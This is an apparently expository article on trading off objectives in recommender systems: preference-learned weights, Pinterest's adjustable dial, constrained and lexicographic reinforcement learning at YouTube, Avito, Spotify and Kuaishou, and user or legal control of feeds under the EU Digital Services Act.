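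Hypervolume, the usual measure of success in this field, does not detect such failures. It is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies dominates, so it rises when the policies are good and widely spread. In Snake and the battle-arena game, an ordinary agent that received no weights had a higher hypervolume than the adjustable one. A company that gives its managers a dial for each objective should therefore test each dial separately.

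### Learning the weights from people

Few people can give an exact weight for revenue, such as 0.9, but most can compare two outcomes. If a manager prefers B (5, 7.5) to A (2, 9.6), the manager's weight on revenue must be at least 0.7. If the same manager prefers B to C (8, 3.6), the weight is at most 1.3, and this range is narrow enough to select a policy.

People sometimes give inconsistent answers, so most methods treat each answer as evidence rather than proof. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring option 1 to option 2 depends on the difference between their utilities:

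*P*(1 preferred to 2) = e^*u*₁ / (e^*u*₁ + e^*u*₂).

The probability is 50% when the utilities are equal and about 88% when they differ by 2. A program can search for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable, then select the comparison with the most uncertain answer as the next question.

This assumes that each objective already has a numerical reward. Often there isn't one, because nobody has a formula for a comfortable ride or a tasteful page. The program then has to learn the objectives from people's comparisons. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), people receive a set of weights on the objectives and choose which of two short recordings is better under those weights. One model can then learn all the objectives, but people have to judge by weights that may not be their own.

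Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object to forcing people to choose between two options. If one drive is faster and the other safer, a person may reasonably be unable to choose, and researchers commonly discard such cases. Drago and colleagues would record "incomparable" as an answer in its own right because it shows where objectives conflict, though this makes learning harder. They prove that with two or more objectives, any model that treats such answers sensibly has a non-convex error function, so a program that improves its estimate step by step can get stuck before it reaches the best one.

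Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, give each person, or "teacher", a separate model. Their method works as follows:

1. The agent explores without any reward and collects varied behaviour.
2. Each teacher compares pairs of short recordings, and the program fits a separate reward model to each teacher's answers.
3. The program trains six policies, each with different weights on the teachers' models. All six learn from the same pool of experience.
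4. The program returns to step 2, updates the reward models and recalculates the rewards for all stored experience.

The result is a menu of six policies. The weights between teachers are never learned, so someone still has to choose.

The main experiments used simulated robots and scripted teachers, programs that answer according to a hidden reward. In one task, one teacher preferred fast running and another a slow gait that saves energy. In all four tasks, LEMUR came closer than five rival methods to matching an agent trained directly on the hidden rewards. Pooling both teachers' answers in one reward model, or averaging their rewards, produced almost no progress. On the running task, 260 comparisons per teacher were enough for adequate policies, compared with 3,900 in the standard set-up. Performance remained reasonable when up to 15% of the answers were wrong, and the method also worked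 with three and four teachers.

However, these scores favor methods that offer several policies. For each teacher, Adikari and colleagues score the best of the six policies for that teacher, while a rival method with one policy has to satisfy both teachers with it. This is fair if each person can use a different policy. If two groups have to share one reservoir or one feed, the scores don't show how good the compromise is.

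In a small test with people, two teachers each made 200 comparisons in under 30 minutes, and one of the resulting policies balanced their preferences. The teachers were the researchers, so the test shows that the method can run on human answers but not that outsiders would find the task easy.

### Pinterest's home feed

Zhou and colleagues applied the idea of choosing later to a live system. For each request, their agent picks two ranking weights, one for saves and one for related-Pin impressions, which are the posts a user sees in a list related to another post. These two terms make up almost 90% of the ranking score. The standard weights are 91.6 for saves and 9.1 for related-Pin impressions. The agent chooses from 49 combinations, with weights from 10 to 200 for saves and from 1 to 30 for related-Pin impressions.

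The team applied a random combination to at most 1.25% of requests to gather data, then trained a neural network on 14 days of these records. The network's inputs are the user's profile, recent actions and context, and one pair of weights. It has two outputs, called value heads, one for each reward.

A dial, *α*, combines the two estimates when the request arrives. The agent picks the pair of weights with the highest value of

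*α* × (estimate for related-Pin impressions) + (1 − *α*) × (estimate for saves).

Suppose one pair of weights gives a 10% chance of a save and a 40% chance of a related-Pin impression, and another gives 13% and 30%. The second pair scores higher only when *α* is below about 0.23. Staff can change *α* by editing a configuration file, and change it back just as quickly if something goes wrong. The agent runs alongside the prediction model, so users don't wait any longer for their feed.

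The team first evaluated 25 settings of the dial on seven further days of random records. For each setting, it kept only the requests whose random pair of weights matched the pair the agent would have chosen, about one in 49, and averaged what those users did. It then picked three settings from the resulting Pareto front for an A/B test and ran each for two weeks on 1% of home-feed traffic. The table shows the changes compared with the standard weights. A successful session has at least one key positive action.

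| Dial *α* | Saves, forecast | Saves, measured | Related-Pin impressions, forecast | Related-Pin impressions, measured | Successful sessions, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The dial moved both measures in the intended direction, and at 0.24 all three measures improved. Zhou and colleagues report correlations between forecast and result of 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for related-Pin impressions, and conclude that the forecasts are reliable enough for choosing settings. But each correlation is based on only three data points, and it shows only that the forecasts rise and fall with the results. The forecasts can still be wrong about whether a setting helps or harms, as at 0.21, where the forecast gain in related-Pin impressions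 did not appear.

A second experiment shows this problem more clearly. It used different settings for three groups of users. Core users had saved something on at least 4 of the past 28 days, casual users had been active on at least 4 of those days, and the third group contained everyone else.

| Users | Dial *α* | Saves, forecast | Saves, measured | Related-Pin impressions, forecast | Related-Pin impressions, measured |
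|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 0.28 (three tests) | +0.02% | −0.09%, +0.36%, −0.11% | +0.75% | −0.30%, −0.20%, −0.33% |
| Casual | 0.07 | +10.34% | +7.62% | +0.49% | +0.10% |
| Casual | 0.14 | +5.04% | +3.36% | +2.53% | +0.58% |
| Casual | 0.18 | +2.36% | +1.90% | +3.26% | +1.02% |
| Others | 0.17 | +4.87% | +1.70% | +0.50% | +0.13% |
| Others | 0.31 | +3.12% | −1.42% | +2.23% | +0.55% |
| Others | 0.35 | +0.70% | −2.44% | +3.23% | +0.73% |

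Casual users gained on both measures at every setting. For the third group, two of the three forecasts for saves were for a gain where the test found a loss, yet the correlation was still 0.929. Core users were forecast to see more related-Pin impressions but saw fewer in all three tests. The forecasts are useful for ranking settings, but a company that relied on them without a live test would sometimes worsen a measure it meant to improve.

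One overall figure also looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues report a total change in saves of −2.19% for the version that most favoured related-Pin impressions. The figures for the other two versions imply that core users make roughly four-fifths of all saves, which would put the total change at about −0.2%.

The team also checked whether the gains came from tailoring the weights to each request or simply from better average weights. The agent's average weight on related-Pin impressions was 11.83, well above the standard 9.1, so the team tested fixed weights equal to the agent's averages. The fixed weights changed saves by −0.24%, related-Pin impressions by +0.07% and successful sessions by +0.02%, compared with +0.12%, +0.21% and +0.11% for the agent.

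Core users had the same setting in all three tests, so the differences between their results show roughly how much of this could be chance. Their results for saves differed by up to 0.47 percentage points, more than the agent's lead of 0.36 points over fixed weights. Their results for successful sessions differed by only 0.05 points, less than the agent's lead of 0.09. The evidence for tailoring is therefore stronger for successful sessions than for saves.

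Data from Alibaba's video platform also suggest that one trade-off does not suit every user. In *Deep Pareto Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, Li and Tuzhilin (2024) measured the conflict between the number of videos watched and the time spent watching. It was strong for 29% of users, with a correlation below −0.7, but weaker for 47%, with a correlation above −0.5. Their system sets the weights automatically for each user and situation. In a live test, it raised the click rate by 2%, videos watched by 5% and viewing time by 7%. It does not give managers a range of trade-offs to choose from, as Pinterest's dial does.

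The Pinterest study shows that a company can choose a trade-off after training and then change it easily. It provides much less evidence about revenue and quality, because saves and related-Pin impressions are both forms of engagement. The rewards also don't measure the amount of engagement, so a request that leads to 200 saves counts the same as a request that leads to one.

### Cost and scale

If the weights must add up to 1, two objectives leave one weight to choose, three leave two and nine leave eight. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine, so training a policy for each quickly becomes impractical. Adding weights also makes Pinterest's evaluation method harder to use, because fewer random requests match the agent's choice. With seven values per weight, one request in 49 would match for two weights, but only one in 343 for three.

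Hayes and colleagues reply that trial and error also takes a lot of computation, because engineers train another agent every time they adjust a single reward. Research papers rarely report these runs. A method that learns many policies together can share experience among them and may need less computation overall.

A more direct solution is to replace the whole collection of policies with one network that takes the weights as an input. Ambadkar and colleagues tested such a network on simulated robots and on a building-control task with nine objectives. It used up to 99% fewer parameters than methods that store separate policies. On the building task, three of the five other methods had not finished after five days. The network scored 22% higher than the better of the remaining two on hypervolume, but less than 2% higher on expected utility, the average score over many possible weights.

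Part of the improvement came from combining the objectives later in each training update. Suppose an action turns out 5 points better than expected for speed and 4 points worse for energy use. With equal weights, the usual method averages these into a signal of 0.5 and learns almost nothing from either. In the researchers' experiments, this cancellation removed 60–65% of the signal. Their method first works out a separate update for each objective, limits its size and only then applies the weights. They also penalise the network if different weights lead to the same behaviour. Without that penalty, the policies for a simulated humanoid robot collapsed into one.

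These results strongly suggest that the amount of computation required need not rule out using many objectives, at least in simulation. People still find it difficult to choose among the outcomes, and Hayes and colleagues list displaying outcomes with many dimensions clearly as an open problem. For feeds with more than two objectives, Zhou and colleagues suggest giving staff only a few adjustable preferences or turning some objectives into constraints.

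## Setting limits and priorities instead of weights

People often know what they would not accept, even when they cannot say how much quality a unit of revenue is worth. An editor may have no opinion on whether revenue deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 but insist that a feed's quality stay at 9 out of 10 or higher. Supporters of limits propose making that minimum a constraint and having the agent maximize revenue while meeting it.

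Limits also lead to a single policy, whereas a coverage set leaves someone to choose among several. In *Fast and Feasible* (2026), Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues give this as a reason for using limits at Avito, a Russian classified-ads site, and add that weighted sums are sensitive to the exact weights. In *Ranking with Long-Term Constraints* (2023), Brantley, Fang and colleagues propose that platform operators, regulators and users state their long-term goals as targets, such as a certain amount of exposure for a group of creators. The platform then meets the targets while reducing engagement as little as possible.

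### How the algorithm finds a weight

The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process. It has the same states, actions and reward vector as the multi-objective version, plus a limit for every objective except one. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, use this form:

maximise *J*₁(*π*) subject to *J*ₖ(*π*) ≥ *c*ₖ for *k* = 2, …, *m*.

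Here *J*ₖ(*π*) is the expected return of policy *π* on objective *k*, and *c*ₖ is the lowest acceptable value.

Suppose a company on the curve *q* = 10 − *r*²/10 wants the most revenue it can get with a quality of at least 9. The limit allows *r*²/10 to be at most 1, so the answer is *r* = √10, or about 3.16. An agent does not know the curve and has to find this point by trial. The usual method turns the limit into part of the score:

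*L* = *r* + *λ*(*q* − 9).

The number *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, is zero or positive and sets how much *L* falls for each unit of missing quality. For any fixed *λ*, the agent has a single reward to maximise. On the curve, *L* equals *r* + *λ*(1 − *r*²/10), which peaks where its slope, 1 − *λr*/5, is zero, so the agent chooses *r* = 5/*λ*. This gives a quality of 9 when *λ* is about 1.58.

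A primal–dual algorithm finds this value by alternating between two steps. It improves the policy for the current multiplier, then raises the multiplier if quality is too low and lowers it if quality is higher than necessary. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

*λ* ← *λ* + 0.5 × (9 − *q*), or 0 if the result is negative.

Starting from a multiplier of 1, the first rounds go as follows.

| Round | Multiplier | Revenue | Quality |
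|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.86 | 9.18 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 3.02 | 9.09 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 3.10 | 9.04 |
| Limit | 1.58 | 3.16 | 9 |

The multiplier is a weight on quality. An agent with fixed weights of 1 on revenue and 1.58 on quality would choose the same policy, but here the company set only the minimum and the algorithm computed the weight. The multiplier also shows roughly how much revenue the company would gain for each unit of quality if it lowered the minimum slightly. Lowering it from 9 to 8.9 would raise revenue by about 0.15, close to 1.58 × 0.1.

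Limits and fixed weights give different results once the system changes. Suppose better-targeted advertisements halve the quality lost at each level of revenue, so the curve becomes *q* = 10 − *r*²/20. With the fixed weights, the agent increases revenue to 6.32 and quality falls to 8. With the limit, quality stays at 9 and revenue rises to 4.47.

### Limits at YouTube, Avito and Spotify

*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a reinforcement learning system at YouTube that maximises long-term user satisfaction subject to limits on secondary objectives. The engineers adopted limits largely because fixed weights were unstable, and they often had to search for new ones after adding a feature or changing a model. In the new system, the weights adjust automatically. YouTube launched it on the Watch page first, then on the Home and Shorts pages.

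*ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to every experiment the company runs. Without limits, a new model may appear to raise satisfaction when it has only let a secondary metric get worse. ACT shows random pairs of videos on a small fraction of requests and collects data on them. For each set of weights it tests, it finds which video in each pair would score higher and averages a measure such as likes over the higher-scoring videos. It then picks the smallest weights that satisfy all the limits and repeats the process regularly, for example every day.

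To test ACT, the engineers used a version of the model that they knew would lower a secondary metric. The metric fell by 13.40% with a hand-set weight and by 2.25% with ACT. The 2.25% drop is still almost three times the 0.8% change that routine retraining typically causes. ACT relies on estimates from past data. Across 100 earlier A/B tests, these estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the live results, so some error is expected.

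Avito applies its limits to each search separately. Its system reorders the results to raise expected revenue from paid promotion, subject to seven limits on relevance and platform quality, including one on fraud. Each limit equals the score of the existing ranking, so the existing order always satisfies them all. An exact solver needs about 0.6 seconds for a page of 50 items, but Avito allows only 0.05 seconds. The team's faster method starts from the existing order and swaps neighbouring items. While the order meets all the limits, the method makes swaps that raise expected revenue. When the order violates a limit, it makes swaps to meet that limit again. After 750 steps, it returns the order with the highest expected revenue among those it found that meet every limit.

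On past searches, this method achieved 63% of the revenue gain the exact solver found. In a 14-day A/B test covering about 56 million searches, revenue rose by 2.0%, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. But the limits apply to predicted relevance and predicted fraud, so how well they protect users depends on how accurate those predictions are.

At Spotify, the multiplier changes while the system is building a single playlist. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, start with a model that picks tracks one at a time and takes earlier picks into account. The team wanted a certain amount of listening to go to a designated set of tracks, without retraining the model. Stochastic primal–dual decoding adds a bonus to the score of each designated track:

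score = relevance + *λb*,

where *b* is the track's contribution to the target, for example 1 for a designated track and 0 for any other. The multiplier starts at 1, and after each pick it becomes

*λ* = exp[−*η* × (contribution so far − contribution due so far)],

where *η* is the step size. Suppose a playlist of 10 tracks needs 3 designated ones, so 0.3 are due per position, and *η* is 0.5. If the first track is a designated one, the playlist is 0.7 ahead and the multiplier falls to 0.70. If it is not, the playlist is 0.3 behind and the multiplier rises to 1.16.

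The team tested the method on 600,000 personalised playlists with about a million users in more than 150 countries. Compared with playlists that had no target, the designated tracks' share of streams rose by 5.44% with the changing multiplier and by 3.60% with a fixed weight. The skip rate rose by 0.16% with the multiplier and by 0.42% with the fixed weight, and total listening time did not suffer. An analysis of past data suggests that the multiplier did better because it places slightly more designated tracks at the top of the playlist, then goes back to ranking by relevance sooner.

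Spotify does not disclose what the designated tracks are, so outsiders cannot judge whether the target serves listeners, artists or the company. The team also varied the target on past data and obtained a Pareto front, so limits can produce a range of trade-offs as well as a single policy.

### Kuaishou's two-stage method

Kuaishou had tried constrained reinforcement learning on short videos several years earlier. Cai and colleagues wanted to maximise watch time without sacrificing interactions such as shares and comments. They found the standard Lagrangian method unsuitable, partly because watch time dominates the rarer signals in a combined reward. Every video produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens without sharing one. The method also needs many slow training runs to find the right multipliers when there are several limits.

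Their method first trains a separate policy for each secondary objective. It then trains the main policy to increase watch time, with a penalty for differing too much from those policies. In the live test, the team treated all interactions as one secondary objective. The table shows the changes compared with the platform's default ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
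|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combined reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only (first stage) | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage method beat the combined reward on all four measures, and Kuaishou fully launched it. The test lasted only a day. Comments fell under the two-stage method, which Cai and colleagues attribute to a conflict with watch time. But the drop was smaller than the 1% change in interactions that they consider statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

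In practice, the penalty in this method works much like another weight and does not enforce a limit in the ordinary sense. The formal problem includes a minimum number of shares or comments, but the training leaves it out and only keeps the policies similar. Staff set the strength of the penalty by hand and used the same value for every objective. In tests on past data, a very strong penalty lowered interactions as well as watch time.

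Two later Kuaishou systems don't use explicit limits either. One of them, *Pantheon* (2025), by Cao, Xu and colleagues, replaced the ranking formula for live-streaming with a neural network that gives each item one score. A program searches for the weight each objective gets in training. The system increased the number of users who click by more than 1%.

In *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2025) give more weight to any objective on which their new model for the main short-video feeds ranks videos less accurately than the existing model. If accuracy for shares falls from 0.70 to 0.68, for example, the weight on shares becomes 0.70/0.68, or about 1.03. The existing model's accuracy on each objective thus acts as a soft minimum. Time spent in the app rose by 1.39%, and a retention measure called seven-day lifetime rose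 by 0.196%.

### Strict priorities

Sometimes people want to rank objectives rather than set a minimum for each. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent maximises the first objective and uses the second only to break ties. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as an example, because some of them take absolute priority over others.

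A strict ordering can sacrifice a large amount of one objective for a tiny gain in another. Suppose quality comes first, and the company must choose between a policy with a revenue of 6 and a quality of 9.00 and one with a revenue of 0.5 and a quality of 9.01. It has to take the second, giving up 5.5 units of revenue for 0.01 units of quality. On the curve, where any increase in revenue lowers quality, an agent that puts quality first shows no advertising, while one that puts revenue first ends up with a quality of 0. Policies tie on the first objective so rarely that the second has no influence.

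One remedy is a tolerance, which makes the agent treat all policies close to the best one as tied. With a tolerance of 1, every policy with a quality of at least 9 is tied, and the agent picks the one that earns 3.16. Another remedy is a threshold above which extra quality doesn't count. With a threshold of 9, the agent picks the same policy, as it does with an ordinary constraint.

The three methods give different results when no policy can reach a quality of 9. Suppose the site has poorer content and its curve is *q* = 8 − *r*²/10. The constrained problem has no solution. An agent with a threshold of 9 drops all advertising to reach a quality of 8, while an agent with a tolerance of 1 accepts a quality of 7 and earns 3.16. Skalse and colleagues recommend lexicographic methods for cases where someone wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe a policy can be.

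They prove that their algorithms eventually reach the right policy under certain conditions. For one family of algorithms, the tolerance must be smaller than the smallest gap in value between any two actions, and that gap is generally unknown in advance. The proof also covers larger tolerances when there are two objectives, but the losses can add up over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 per action can reduce total return by up to 1.

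Experiments by Skalse and colleagues show two ways priorities can go wrong. In a simulated grid with unsafe squares, the safest agent earned no reward, although two other lexicographic agents combined reasonable safety with the highest rewards. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every agent collided about as often as one that acted at random, and the lexicographic agents improved at reaching their destination instead. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it would be dangerous for a real vehicle to pursue its destination while still failing to avoid collisions.

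Thresholds on a total return are even harder to learn, because whether the agent needs more quality depends on how much it has already collected, which the current state may not show. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without guarantees. The Bellman equation, which standard algorithms use to split a long task into the next reward and the value of everything after it, does not apply to these methods. Some of them also fail to reach the goal.

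Researchers have begun to use ranked rewards to train language models. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to write research proposals, which another model marks on nine yes-or-no points. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks and a sound method. The secondary points are layout, writing, innovation and length. The reward counts only the primary points once a proposal meets at least four of them, and all nine points otherwise.

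As printed, this formula doesn't always give the primary points priority. A proposal that meets three primary and all four secondary points scores 7, while one that meets all five primary points and no secondary points scores 5. Counting each primary point five times and each secondary point once would restore the intended order, with scores of 19 and 25.

The trained model still improved on the primary points. After one round of written feedback, 58% of its proposals had a sound method, compared with 39% for the untrained model given the same kind of feedback. The share that dealt properly with risks rose from 19% to 35%, while the share that kept to the required length fell from 33% to 18%. This looks like the effect of a priority list, but the main experiments can't show that the ranking caused it because they don't compare the ranked reward with a plain count of the nine points.

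### Problems with limits

A constraint on an expected return allows bad cases as long as good ones make up for them. For example, a company choosing among the earlier policies B (5, 7.5), C (8, 3.6) and D (6.5, 5.4) might want the best quality with a revenue of at least 6. The Lagrangian method cannot pick D because no weighted sum selects it. The multiplier settles around 1.3, and the agent switches between B and C. Using B for two-thirds of sessions and C for the rest gives an average of (6, 6.2), which meets the limit even though two-thirds of the sessions earn less than 6. That hardly matters for revenue, but it would matter if the limit were on the harmful content that any one person sees.

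Averaging over time can also help. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that a site with an exposure target for a group of items can show them on days when visitors want them, and need to boost their scores only when the group falls behind schedule. The paper shows that this boost, which began as a rule of thumb, is a form of the Lagrangian method.

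Limits can also be impossible to meet together. On the original curve, the highest quality possible at a revenue of 4 is 8.4, so no policy can meet limits of at least 4 for revenue and at least 9 for quality. An algorithm that keeps raising the multipliers until both limits hold will never finish. Avito avoids this by starting from limits that its existing ranking already meets. Moor and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method can miss its target, but only for targets that can be met. A larger step size tightens the bound but reduces relevance somewhat.

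A poorly chosen limit can force a platform to show content that hardly anyone wants. De Pasquale and colleagues imagine 210 users and three creators: one with broad appeal, one whom 10 users particularly like, and one whose work hardly anyone values. Without limits, the second, niche creator gets less than 5% of the exposure and probably leaves. Guaranteeing each creator 10% of the exposure helps the niche creator but lowers the total relevance of what people see by about 13%. About three-quarters of that loss comes from showing the third creator. Setting each creator's minimum according to the relevance of their work protects the niche creator without promoting the third.

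Once the agent meets a minimum, it gains nothing by exceeding it. Suppose the site with poorer content sets a minimum quality of 7 and earns 3.16, then improves its content until its curve is *q* = 10 − *r*²/10. Under the limit, revenue rises to 5.48 and quality stays at 7. With the equivalent fixed weights, revenue would have stayed at 3.16 and quality would have risen to 9. ACT is also designed to set the weight on a secondary objective to zero if the ranking already meets that objective's limit. Limits therefore work better for side conditions, such as a minimum share of new videos, than for goals people always want more of.

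Choosing a limit also means choosing a trade-off, even if nobody states it. On the original curve, a minimum quality of 8 implies that the last unit of quality is worth 1.12 units of revenue. That rises to 1.58 for a minimum of 9 and 2.24 for a minimum of 9.5. Seeing the multiplier may make a manager less sure about a minimum of 9. Starting from current performance, as Avito does, avoids this decision but keeps whatever trade-off the old ranking made. De Pasquale and colleagues likewise separate meeting a target from the harder question of how to set it.

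## Leaving the choice to users, stakeholders or the law

Weights, dials and limits usually leave the company that runs a feed in charge of the trade-off. Supporters of the fourth view want someone other than the agent and its engineers to decide, and the system to carry out the decision. The decision-maker could be a user who picks a chronological feed, a panel that votes on the weights, or a lawmaker who bans certain kinds of ranking.

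### The case for an outside decision

Pinterest's tests showed how each reward affected revenue and long clicks. No test can show which result is better, because that depends on how much weight users' interests should get, and engineers have no special authority on that question. The company also has a stake in the answer because it collects the revenue. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, argues that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an incentive to steer people towards the feed where it can show the most advertisements based on their interests and behaviour.

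Internal documents from US lawsuits show how revenue can influence such decisions. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that TikTok's management would accept at most a 5% drop in viewing time from new tools to help minors and heavy users limit their screen time. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, the heaviest-using tenth spent more than four hours a day on the app, so 5% came to about 12 minutes. One employee warned that the tools could reduce revenue because these users see advertisements. The constraint TikTok set protected viewing time rather than the users. Most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' arguments, and the companies say they have not yet been able to present their own evidence fully.

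### Settings and feedback buttons

The most familiar user control is a button such as "not interested". Pressing it gives the system more data for predicting what the user will do, but the company still sets the weight on each prediction. Suppose one press raises X's estimate that the user will reject similar posts from 0.1% to 1%. With the December weight of −55.72, the score of those posts falls by 0.50, as much as if the chance of a like had dropped by 71 percentage points. On a platform that gives rejections a small weight, the same press would barely lower the score.

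Other signals can also outweigh the "not interested" button. In the interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), one participant had finished a long video and then had to mark related posts "not interested" several times to reduce the video's influence. Twelve participants had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them.

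In 2022, the browser maker Mozilla ran a randomised experiment to measure the effect of YouTube's feedback buttons. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports 22,722 participants and about 568 million recommended videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*, volunteers installed a browser plug-in that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. The researchers then reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos to judge whether later recommendations resembled the rejected ones.

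In an experiment on YouTube's user controls, the "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations compared with a control group, according to DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%, according to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*. In an accompanying survey of 2,758 people, 39.3% felt that the controls made no difference to their recommendations. YouTube may have changed its buttons since 2022, but the gap between 43% and 11% shows how much users' control over recommendations depends on what the company makes each button do.

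A user could instead set a target, such as half as many unwanted videos. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) proposes meeting such a target with a statistical method called conformal risk control. The system estimates how likely the user is to reject each item and replaces items whose estimate is above a cut-off. It uses past data to set the cut-off so that the expected amount of unwanted content stays within the user's target. The guarantee holds only on average, so a particular person or session can still get more unwanted content than the target.

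### Feeds built by outsiders

Bluesky, a social network with more than 45 million users, lets outsiders write the whole ranking rule for custom feeds. When a user opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a program run by the feed's creator or a hosting service, and the program returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed that picks out posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows and shows the newest first, without weighting likes or replies.

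Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Most of the creators use simple rules, such as including every post with a certain hashtag. Some restrict their feeds to a list of approved accounts, and one computes personalised recommendations.

Feed creators also make their own decisions about revenue and quality. One of Bluesky's largest news feeds carries advertisements in about 2% of its posts. Its creator approves each advertisement and earned an estimated $2,000 to $3,000 from them in a year. Every advertisement carries a hashtag that readers can mute. Another creator pointed out that people can easily copy a simple hashtag feed and offer it without advertisements. This competition limits how much quality a creator can trade for revenue, whereas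 Facebook users cannot move to a rival's ranking of the same posts.

However, Bluesky has advantages over outside creators. A tool developer told Zhou, Wang and Zhang that the company's own Discover feed can use clicks and views that others cannot see, although one creator said Bluesky had recently begun to share detailed interaction data. Most creators are unpaid hobbyists, and only three of the 24 had built their own infrastructure. By the end of the study, the most-liked custom feed was a personalised "For You" feed. Many people apparently want something close to what large platforms already provide, even when they can choose the ranking rules freely.

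### Panels and votes

When people have to share one feed, they need a way to combine their preferences. Suppose revenue *r* and quality *q* trade off along the curve *q* = 10 − *r*²/10, and a panel sets the weight on revenue while the weight on quality stays at 1. Readers want a revenue weight of 0.4, creators 0.6 and the company 1.4. If the panel uses the average, 0.8, the feed has a revenue of 4 and a quality of 8.4. But the company can ask for 2 instead of 1.4, which raises the average to 1 and moves the feed to a revenue of 5 and a quality of 7.5, closer to what the company wanted.

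The median avoids this problem. It gives a weight of 0.6 and an outcome of (3, 9.1), however far the company exaggerates. That weight would also win a majority vote against any other, because creators would side with the company against anything lower and with readers against anything higher. This works only when the panel sets a single weight. With several weights, there may be no combination that beats every alternative, and the order of the votes can then determine the result.

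Votes on individual posts are easier to organise than votes on weights. One of the Bluesky creators runs a feed that lets any reader add a post by replying to it with a certain keyword. Zhou, Wang and Zhang also describe a proposal in which users democratically delegate curation to people or communities they trust. In both cases someone still decides who may take part. On Bluesky the feed's creator decides, and the creators interviewed said they listen to feedback but keep the final decision.

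### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users some choice by law. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) sets out the two main provisions. Under Article 27, platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, Article 27(3) requires a "directly and easily accessible" function that lets users choose one and change it at any time. Article 38 applies to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict such things as a person's interests or behaviour.

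Neither article requires a platform to publish numerical weights or put quality before revenue. Article 38 removes the user's profile from the ranking and lets the platform decide what replaces it. According to CheckFirst's *Understanding Your New Rights Under the EU's Digital Services Act*, Instagram and Facebook offer a chronological feed, while TikTok shows popular videos. A chronological feed sorts posts by time, so the weights on predicted likes and replies no longer matter. A feed of popular videos can still favour whatever gets the most engagement, but it does so in the same way for everyone. The legal analysis *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that Article 38 also covers advertising, because recommender systems select advertisements too. If so, a user who opts out would also stop getting advertisements based on profiling, which could cost the platform revenue.

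The most important test of these rules so far came from a private lawsuit. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Bits of Freedom and other groups complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 that Meta prevented users from making a non-profiled feed their default. Meta offered a chronological feed but switched users back after they closed the app. Bits of Freedom then sued in Amsterdam, and the district court ruled in its favour on 2 October 2025. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court reasoned that choosing a non-profiled feed takes a deliberate act, so moving to another part of the app cannot count as a decision to undo it. The court also reasoned that making people choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

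The court ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice when they change sections or reopen the app, and to make the option easy to find. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4% of users still did not have them in mid-March. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta was contesting only procedural points, such as whether the case was urgent. It has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court and maintains that the European Commission and other regulators should handle the issue, rather than national courts.

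*Beyond the Checkbox* shows why compliance audits may miss such problems. Meta's auditors inspected Facebook and reported that the control was available and easy to access, but overlooked how people experience it. The Amsterdam court reached the opposite conclusion about several parts of the same service. On the day of the appeal ruling, EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, filed a complaint with the Belgian regulator accusing YouTube of using deceptive design to steer people back to the profiled feed.

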